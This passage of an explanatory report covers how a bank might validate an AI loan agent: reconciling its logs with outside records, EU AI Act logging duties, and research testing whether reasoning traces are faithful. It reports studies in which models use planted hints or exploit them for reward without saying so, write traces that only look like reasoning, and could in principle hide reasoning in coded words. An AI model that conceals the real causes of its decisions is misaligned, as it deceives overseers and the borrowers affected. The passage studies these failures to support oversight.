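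A bug can make a log misleading, just as dishonesty can. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing tool calls in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so the problem seems to lie with particular harnesses.

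Careful readers often miss altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and gave readers the altered and original versions separately. The best-performing language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparison with a separate record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger that the harness did not control, which recorded the traffic between harness and model and the programs the agent started. They then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to a loan agent. The principle should carry over, since accountants have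 long compared a company's books with its bank's statements for the same reason.

### Reviewing the log

The hypothetical bank already has several outside records to compare with its log. The credit bureau bills it for each query, and the loan system records each application and decision. A query that is on the bill but not in the log reveals a gap in the log, and a logged query that the bureau never received is at least as worrying.

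Zhao explains why this check has to come first. Suppose two histories of March leave identical logs, but in one of them the agent also took an unlogged action that broke a rule. No method that uses only the log can distinguish them. So to support the claim that the agent always follows the policy, the validator needs both a log without breaches and evidence that nothing relevant is missing from it.

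Nobody can read every run closely, so the validator samples by risk. In the invented trial, a sensible sample would include all 72 disagreements with underwriters, the largest loans, and any run with errors or retries. Declines need extra attention because a declined loan has no repayment record to show that the decision was wrong. The validator should also sample the remaining files at random, since cases chosen for risk can't show how common problems are overall. Even if the random sample finds no failures, it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

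A short program could check some rules on every log, such as whether the agent always queried the bureau before making a recommendation. Instructions in ordinary language are harder to check, and Microsoft Research built a tool called AgentPex for them. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes how AgentPex uses a language model to extract explicit rules, such as required steps and forbidden sequences, from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Other calls to a language model then judge whether the record of a run complies with each set of rules.

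Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The runs came from three models that have since been replaced. The benchmark gives full marks when the agent leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer the right things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks on 58 runs, but 48 of these (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two of a customer's seven flight bookings but didn't check that the cancellations had gone through.

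The 83% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it need not affect the result. Other violations were serious. For example, the model o4-mini changed accounts in seven instances without first checking the customer's identity, which the rules required.

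The reported breaches seem fairly trustworthy. Human reviewers checked 15 judgements, including 13 reported breaches, and found no false alarms. The other two were runs that the tool had passed, too few to show much about the breaches it missed. AgentPex also can't replace a check on results. Its score for following output rules, with the cut-off set at 65 out of 100, flagged only 48% of the runs that failed the benchmark, and some database errors aren't visible in the conversation at all. But checking a run costs only about two cents, so the bank could check all 1,200 trial files for less than $25.

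A validator who finds a failure will want to know where it began. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system with fifteen failure detectors and two tools for finding root causes. The detectors look for problems such as contradictory instructions, malformed data and actions that don't match the stated reasoning. Most use a language model as a judge, and a few apply fixed rules. Mulian and colleagues ran the detectors on logs of CUGA, IBM's general-purpose agent, as it attempted 24 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Running the tasks with three different models produced 1,940 model calls. The detectors were very sensitive, and many of the minor problems they flagged caused no failure.

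Comparing a failed run with a successful one can improve the diagnosis of the failure. Mulian and colleagues collected 26 pairs of runs in which one model succeeded at a task and another failed. They had a judge model diagnose each failure, once from the failed run alone and once from both runs. On manual inspection, the diagnosis from both runs was better in 12 pairs and similar in the other 14. In a task about the days left on a Spotify subscription, the judge first attributed the failure to the agent that wrote the final answer. Given both runs, it traced the failure to a rounding error in the code. A validator could similarly compare the bakery's log with that of a similar business the agent approved.

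The IBM team then revised CUGA's prompts and tested it on 204 web tasks. The share it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. These gains suggest that the diagnoses were useful as a group. But the team changed several parts of the prompts together and reported no comparison with equally careful revisions made without the tools, so the gains don't confirm any single diagnosis. A "root cause" here means the step at which the run went wrong, such as the line of code that rounded incorrectly, so identifying it doesn't explain why the network wrote that line.

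### Replaying a case

The validator can also run a logged case again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter freezes the environment or supplies set responses. A live rerun of the bakery's file next spring might fetch a newer credit history, so a different recommendation could be correct. In a controlled replay, the validator has to decide what happens if the agent makes a request that it didn't make in the original run.

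Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. On one task, resolving errors in trading data, Claude Sonnet 4 ran each of 50 cases three times. The recorded decision was the same all three times in 84% of cases, but the sequence of tools was the same in only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", though only one called the tool that alerts a person. The 84% needs some caution because the software recorded "quarantine" by default when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, and the logs don't show which entries were defaults.

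The number of reruns also affects such figures. If an agent recommends "decline" with probability 0.9 and "approve" with probability 0.1, independently on each run, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.73. For eight runs, the probability falls to about 0.43, although the agent is no less consistent.

Some variation arises because models pick their words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that hosted models vary even at a temperature of zero, and that some current models may not accept the setting. Hosted models can vary because a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change how the computer rounds its sums. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore recommends storing the model's output and reporting how often a replay produces the same action.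 A model running on the bank's own computer, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, can reproduce a run exactly.

The tools can also cause variation. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed fixed code from 71 failed AppWorld runs, so the model could not choose differently. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. They still found four differences in stored data despite matching outputs, so a replay that looks identical may have left the system in a different state.

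The changes hardest for a bank to notice are those its model provider makes. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving equipment without changing the address customers send requests to. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheap way to look for such changes. They send the model the letter "x", record the probabilities it gives for the first piece of its reply, and compare the averages over time. They monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. The method can detect very slight retraining, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also requires a service to reveal its probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could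 reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

*Silent Updates* (2026) argues that compliance documentation may therefore describe a different model from the one customers receive. The "September model" in the bakery's log could have changed since the trial. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers test each update themselves and block it if it fails. This is good practice when the provider lets customers stay on the old version while they test. If the update is silent, the bank can only discover it after it has taken effect.

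### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, under the current wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender, for example, must work out which fields it needs.

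Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. A bank that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name would usually be both provider and deployer, even if it bought the language model.

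None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons. Assessing a baker who trades as an individual would therefore count, but assessing an incorporated bakery probably wouldn't. Most systems already in service when the duties begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

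Zhao points out that Article 12 requires records but does not specify which ones would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that logs of system events miss failures in how people and AI share the work, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody really exercises. The eight-second confirmation in the bakery's log may be an example. A bank could keep that entry for six months, as the law requires, without learning whether the officer had considered the file.

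### Whether a large enough log is a theory

Once outside records confirm the log, the bank can use it to settle most questions about what happened with the bakery's file. The bank can show an examiner what the agent received, looked up and recommended, and whose account confirmed the decision. It can also find breaches of any written rule if the log contains the necessary fields. The log doesn't show why the agent made its recommendation, because it would look the same whether the agent compared the reserves with the policy or reacted to the words "three weeks" in the officer's notes. It also contains no results for files that nobody submitted.

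A defender of logs might reply that these gaps shrink as the log grows. With enough files, an analyst could fit a statistical model that predicts the agent's recommendation from the facts in each file. That model would be a theory of the agent's behaviour, and if it predicts well, it may be all the validator needs. Banks have long built credit scorecards in much this way, using records of who repaid, without explaining the mechanism that leads a borrower to repay.

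If the fitted model correctly predicts the agent's recommendations for next month, the validator has evidence about how the agent handles files of that kind. The validator could also use an unexpected pattern, such as a high rate of declines for seasonal businesses, to decide what to test next.

Predictions for unfamiliar files depend on what the analyst assumes when fitting the model. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a business can combine in about a million ways. A bank that reviews 5,000 files a year would need more than two centuries to see each combination once, even if none repeated. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how the facts combine, such as that their effects add up. Without a formula to consult, the validator can check that assumption only on combinations that someone has tried, and even those results may be out of date if the provider has updated the system without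 notice.

More data doesn't help when two facts always occur together. Suppose the seasonal businesses in the log are exactly the ones with low reserves. The agent might be declining businesses because they have low reserves or because they are seasonal. Both theories fit the log, and would still fit it after another million files of the same kind. To separate them, the validator would have to run the agent on a file where the two facts differ, such as one for a seasonal business with ample reserves.

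## Testing whether a reasoning trace is faithful

In the bakery's log, the model wrote that the bakery had three weeks of reserves against a required eight, which seems to explain the recommendation. If that shortfall did cause the recommendation, the validator can read the reason in the log and has much less need to build test files to find it.

Many researchers already treat reasoning traces as accounts of how a model reached its answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that worked with reasoning traces. They estimated that 217 of the papers relied on traces in this way, including three of the 13 on law and finance. Barez and colleagues consider this a mistake unless someone has checked the traces. Researchers have developed several ways to check them.

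### Plausible, valid and faithful

A trace is *plausible* if readers find it convincing. The bakery's trace is plausible because an underwriter could have written it.

A trace is *valid* if its steps are correct and support the conclusion. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask that each step follow the rules of its subject and that the steps agree with one another and with the answer. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying a tool call, to a reader's impression that the reasoning looks right. The bakery's trace passes if the bank statements show three weeks of reserves and the policy requires eight.

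Faithfulness depends on what caused the decision, so a trace can be faithful or valid without being both. Suppose the trace says the agent declined the bakery because its reserves were low. If the reserves were low but the agent actually declined because of the address, the trace is valid but unfaithful. If the agent misread three months of reserves as three weeks and declined for that reason, the trace is faithful but invalid, though it would still convince anyone who hadn't read the bank statements. Comparing the trace with the statements would expose the misreading but not the reliance on the address.

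Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful trace. Each step should be relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the trace should disclose every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, although they concede that a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately, so soundness fits better under validity. For them, a correct account of the main causes and how they combined is enough, even if it doesn't describe every internal computation. That is roughly what the validator wants to know about the bakery.

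### Two routes from the file to the answer

A language model writes text in small pieces, and each piece can draw on everything before it. When the loan agent's model writes "decline", it can draw on the trace, but also on the application, the address and the loan officer's notes, so it doesn't have to use the trace.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem as one of two routes. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, a faithful answer depends on the prompt through the trace (*P* → *C* → *A*), while an unfaithful one takes a shortcut past it (*P* → *A*). They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

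- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has only the trace can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. *I* stands for mutual information, so for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

The bakery's trace is sufficient, since anyone reading it would expect a decline. It would be incomplete if files with equivalent traces got different recommendations in different neighbourhoods. To test necessity, the validator has to edit the trace and check whether the recommendation changes, because a transcript alone can't show whether the model used what it wrote.

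Jia and colleagues turned these conditions into measurements. Some block the answer's access to the prompt or the trace, and others calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each. They tested the measurements on two models, using cases where the model's answer had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure, which blocks access to the trace, ranked the models in the wrong order. Two models are a small sample for testing a measure, and calculating sensitivity requires the model's weights, which the hypothetical bank doesn't have. The bank can still look for the shortcut by adding something to the prompt and checking whether it appears in the trace.

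### Planting a hint

The usual version of this test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model gave the hint as a reason in its trace.

If the hint caused the switch and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause.

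Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

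Those models predate *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a trace that looks thorough may still be unfaithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers made traces modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, less than 2% of their traces included this.

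*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from the same two collections. Young judged the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether each trace depended on the hint. In the second, keyword rules passed any trace that used the hint's typical language, and a panel of three other models judged the rest. The table gives the share of influenced answers whose traces passed. It omits a sixth hint, which reordered the options without adding text.

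| What the hint claims | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
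| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint ranks second from the bottom under one method and first under the other. A model might write that a professor favours option B, claim to work the problem out independently, and then choose B. The keyword rules would pass that trace, while a stricter judge might not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of twelve models under Sonnet and first under the keyword method, although Young considers the ranking of models stable across the two. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced it.

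The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judging was also broader, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies. Every model Young tested sometimes failed to mention a hint that had influenced its answer, from about one in ten influenced answers for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to about six in ten for Seed-1.6-Flash. Model size was a poor predictor of how often models acknowledged hints.

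Disclosure rates also cover only the answers that a hint changed. The five hints in the table changed the answer in about 34% of hinted runs, so in roughly one hinted run in ten, a hint changed the answer and the trace did not pass. A bank would also care about that number, because a model does less damage when hints seldom change its answers, even if it never mentions them.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A loan officer who sees only the agent's closing summary may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the trace.

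In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts traces as unfaithful when they may only be incomplete, since any short text has to leave out some of what happened in a large network. They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces influenced by the hint failed. They then replaced failed traces with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the models had been using text that didn't mention the hint. A hint can therefore affect the answer by changing what the model writes. The bakery's address might similarly lead the model to write more sternly about its reserves, and so affect the answer through the trace without the validator learning that the address played a part.

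Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. For one of the three models, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. A model that mentions the hint only one time in eight would produce a similar figure, because the chance of at least one mention in sixteen independent traces is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 88%. The bakery's log contains only one trace, so it could be much less likely to include a mention. Repeated sampling is more useful for finding influences, though it barely helped when the hint was in a data tag or a visual mark.

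Hint tests may also measure faithfulness in the cases least likely to produce it. A capable model can answer many exam questions without writing anything down, and a hint makes them easier by supplying an answer. If the model doesn't need the trace, it can leave things out without affecting its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found some support for this concern in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They gave a small reasoning model 100 stories whose readers largely agreed that the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. After a hint that the author had done nothing wrong, only 15% did, because the model had usually settled on the hinted verdict before it started to write.

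So we shouldn't generalize a poor result on a hint test to long calculations, and other studies find traces more informative when the task is hard. But a large part of a bank's work is easy loan files that arrive with hints already in them. A loan officer may write "great customer, hoping to get this one through", and a resubmitted application may include the agent's own earlier recommendation. The second case resembles the hint that Sonnet found models disclosed least often.

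### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Other tests edit the trace and leave the prompt unchanged. Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using an Anthropic model that is now obsolete. They generated 100 traces for each question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested whether a model needed its trace by cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with all of it, the reasoning probably came after the decision. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

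In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into the reasoning trace, and the first model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model had clearly used the altered sentence. If the answer had stayed at 7.2%, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the trace or noticed the mistake.

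Two further edits tested whether traces help for reasons other than their stated reasoning. Rewording the beginning of a trace made little difference to accuracy, so the choice of words doesn't seem to carry hidden information. Replacing the whole trace with rows of dots gave no benefit over having no trace, so extra computing time alone did not explain why traces helped.

The results varied so much by task that a validator can't assume they apply to loan files. A model's answers can also depend on a trace even where it barely improves accuracy. On one set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other set except the algebra.

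These edits can show whether the model uses the text, which is the necessity condition, but not whether the text is complete. If the validator changed "three weeks" to "ten weeks" in the bakery's trace and the recommendation became "approve", that would show that the sentence about reserves matters, but the address might also affect the recommendation without appearing in the trace. The bank would also need a provider that lets customers submit an edited trace. Otherwise, it may be able to run a cruder but easier version of the cutting test by running the same files with reasoning switched off and counting how many recommendations change.

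### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Researchers who have access to a model's internal activity can look for the answer while the model is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- a *probe*, which is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's internal activity;
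- *forced answering*, which means cutting the trace short and making the model answer;
- a *monitor*, which is another language model that reads the unfinished trace and decides whether it already points to an answer.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has kept writing as though undecided after its answer was predictable from its activations. Boppana and colleagues call such a trace "performative". When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence from the first step.

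The gap was larger on easier questions. Boppana and colleagues calculated how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved over the course of the trace. A value near zero means they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the values were 0.435 and 0.227. This supports the objection about easy questions, although GPT-OSS still had a sizeable gap on the hard ones. When related models were compared on the easier set, the answer was also readable earlier in the largest model. A trace that is informative for today's model may therefore be less informative after an upgrade, if the bank's files are easy for the new model.

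Some of DeepSeek-R1's apparent hesitation reflected real uncertainty. On the easier questions, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that each "wait" marks the point where the model switched answers.

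*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison at every step, across nine open models and seven sets of problems. The researchers estimated from the network's activity whether the model had committed to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% came from steps where the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Much of this text therefore seems to have contributed little to the answer.

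The 61.9% figure measures timing, and the measure is unstable. Three Qwen2.5 models, in order of size, scored about 0.90, 0.19 and 0.90 on this measure with the same exam questions. Faithfulness is unlikely to be so much lower in only the middle-sized model, so the scores may be affected by how each model words its answers.

Li and colleagues also found that traces tended to improve accuracy most where the timing matched worst. This conflicts less than it appears to with the finding that harder questions produce more genuine reasoning. The association depends heavily on one set of planning puzzles, and it was not statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values. On GPQA, which both groups used, all nine models had fairly good agreement, between 0.70 and 0.81.

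An early answer doesn't prove that the stated reason is false. The loan agent's model might settle on "decline" as soon as it has processed the bank statements, because the reserves are low, and then write a paragraph about the reserves. That paragraph would correctly state the cause of the decision even though it was written afterward. Lanham and colleagues made the same point about their cutting test. A validator can take an early answer as a sign that the trace may be a justification, but needs a different test to establish whether it gives the real reason.

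Researchers can also use internal readouts to look for the influence itself. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as a language model that read the entire trace, and probes applied after the trace did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal activity behind each piece of the trace into words, then train a classifier on these translations to find where a trace becomes unfaithful. The hypothetical bank would need the provider's help to use either method on a hosted model.

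### Whether readers can find the steps that mattered

Even when a trace contains the real reasoning, a reviewer has to find it among hundreds of lines. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using mathematics problems. They first measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model 50 times from every point in a trace and counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

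importance = *P*(original answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(original answer, continuing before it)

They called a step consequential if it clearly shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The remarks look alike, but the first didn't change the probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

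In the main test, which used traces from a small model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The best off-the-shelf judge did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of what a perfect judge could have achieved with such noisy measurements. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically to find consequential steps. When these models flagged only the top 0.5% of steps, 55–60% of the flagged steps were consequential if the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% if it was right. Consequential steps may be easier to find in wrong solutions because the damaging step is often the last line, where the model states its answer.

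This is a problem for anyone reviewing a loan agent, since most of the traces will belong to recommendations that look right. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers, so an experienced underwriter might do better on loan files, but the bank would have to show that.

Their measure also misses some steps that the model needs. If the model would have written "reserves cover three weeks" on every run, restarting just before that sentence always reproduces it, so its measured importance is zero even if the recommendation depends on it. The measure identifies points where the outcome could still have changed, and the validator would need to edit the sentence to find out whether the model relied on it.

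### Right answers with invalid steps

Checking validity is easier than checking faithfulness. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how safe it is to skip the validity check when the answer is right. They trained very small language models on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. A program generated each problem, so another program could check every step of the solution against the problem.

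The main model was trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Some of these answers were probably correct by luck, since answering zero every time would score about 15%. But a validator who assumed the traces would stay valid on harder problems because they were valid on familiar ones would have been wrong.

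More than half of the 750 had correct arithmetic and no undefined terms, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Two quantities can have the same value, so a model can take the right number from the wrong place. The bakery's trace could have this fault if the model took "three weeks" from the loan officer's remark about an oven repair and the bank statements happened to give the same figure.

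Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. When they scrambled the words in the first tenth of each trace's sentences, accuracy hardly changed, although none of the traces the model produced was valid. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. This result is less surprising given that a model trained without traces reached 88%.

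These were tiny models on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace may be an accurate record of a mistaken calculation. The more practical finding for the bank is that a correct recommendation doesn't show that the steps before it were valid, particularly on files longer or more unusual than those in the trial.

### What to run and what to report

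The hypothetical bank can run some of these tests with ordinary access to its agent, while others depend on the provider:

| Test | What the bank needs | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Ordinary access to the agent | How often the hint changed the recommendation, and how often the trace gave it as a reason |
| Switch reasoning off | A setting that allows this | Share of recommendations that changed |
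| Edit the trace | A provider that accepts edited traces | Share that changed after an important step was cut or altered |
| Read internal activity | Help from the provider, or an open model | How early the answer was readable, on easy and hard files |
| Check the steps | The log and the source documents | Share of traces in which every figure came from the right place |

The hint test should come first because it takes little effort and checks directly for undisclosed causes. The validator might choose 200 files from the trial, including many borderline ones, and run each five times unchanged. Then the validator adds something that the lending policy tells the agent to disregard, such as a manager's guess at the outcome or an earlier recommendation, and runs each file five more times. The unhinted runs are needed because the agent's answers vary even without a hint, so a single changed answer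 could be due to chance. Changing the facts of the case, such as the reserves, is a separate test of the reasons the agent gives.

Before reading any traces, the validator should write down what counts as disclosure. "Mentions the manager" is a much weaker standard than "gives the manager's view as a reason for the recommendation". Two people should apply the rule separately to a sample of traces, and the report should include how often they agreed. They need the full traces, because if the provider supplies only summaries, the results apply only to the summaries.

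Suppose the hint changes the recommendation on 30 of the 200 files, and the traces mention the hint in 18 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 60%, but with only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The validator should report the counts, the interval, and the 12 undisclosed cases. It should also report separate figures for easy and borderline files, since an average could hide a large difference between them.

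Barez and colleagues and Nwadike and colleagues both want researchers to publish such evidence whenever they use traces to support a claim about reasoning. A validation report should meet the same standard and state the model version, the exact wording of each hint, and which tests the bank couldn't run. A good score would support a narrow claim, such as that the agent usually discloses a manager's opinion when that opinion sways it. It wouldn't establish that the agent discloses the influence of a neighbourhood, because the tests didn't include that hint. Because the provider can change the model without notice, the bank should repeat the hint test on a schedule as well as after each announced update.

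## When reasoning traces are informative enough to use

A trace can be useful evidence without being a full explanation, as long as it lets the validator detect the problem they are looking for. For example, if the loan agent always writes down each figure and its tax year before using it, the validator can catch a figure from the wrong year.

Researchers who defend traces mostly accept that models often fail to mention simple hints they used. But a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so these researchers expect traces to be more informative when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

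### Tasks that need written steps

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply 4,827 by 9,316. Their written work shows the intermediate results because they couldn't have reached the answer without writing them down.

Language models have a similar limit. Nearly all the leading ones are transformers, which produce each piece of text (a *token*) by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack. If the model needs to build further on a result from a late layer, it has to write that result as text and read it on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace.

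*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper based on this argument. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper adds a second premise, that people can by default understand what the model writes because it learned to write from human text. This premise is an observation about current models and doesn't follow from their architecture, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code.

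Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning from habit on a task it could have done silently. Reading such traces will still catch some problems, but a clean trace is weak evidence that there are none. A validator would learn something alarming if the agent wrote that it was declining the bakery because of the neighbourhood, but very little if the trace didn't mention the neighbourhood, because an address can sway a model without any written steps.

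*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much computation a model can do in sequence between one readable token and the next. It breaks the network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations that passes through no readable text. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Summing eight numbers, for example, adds three to the depth because it takes three rounds (four pairs, then two pairs, then one).

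For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, the depth is 11,662. Making the text four times longer adds only 40 operations, so a thicker loan file gives the model hardly any more room for silent step-by-step work. A trace of 1,000 tokens, on the other hand, allows a chain up to about 1,000 times as long.

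These counts are for elementary arithmetic, and no one has worked out how they convert to underwriting tasks. Still, the bakery's file is probably well within the limit, since the agent only has to find two numbers and compare them. A monthly cash forecast for a boatyard is more likely to need written steps, because each month's borrowing depends on the previous month's balance.

### METR's harder clues

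In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checked whether traces become more informative when a model needs them. It adapted an Anthropic test in which hints gave the answer directly. METR wrote 131 clues, some just as simple and others that required calculation. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

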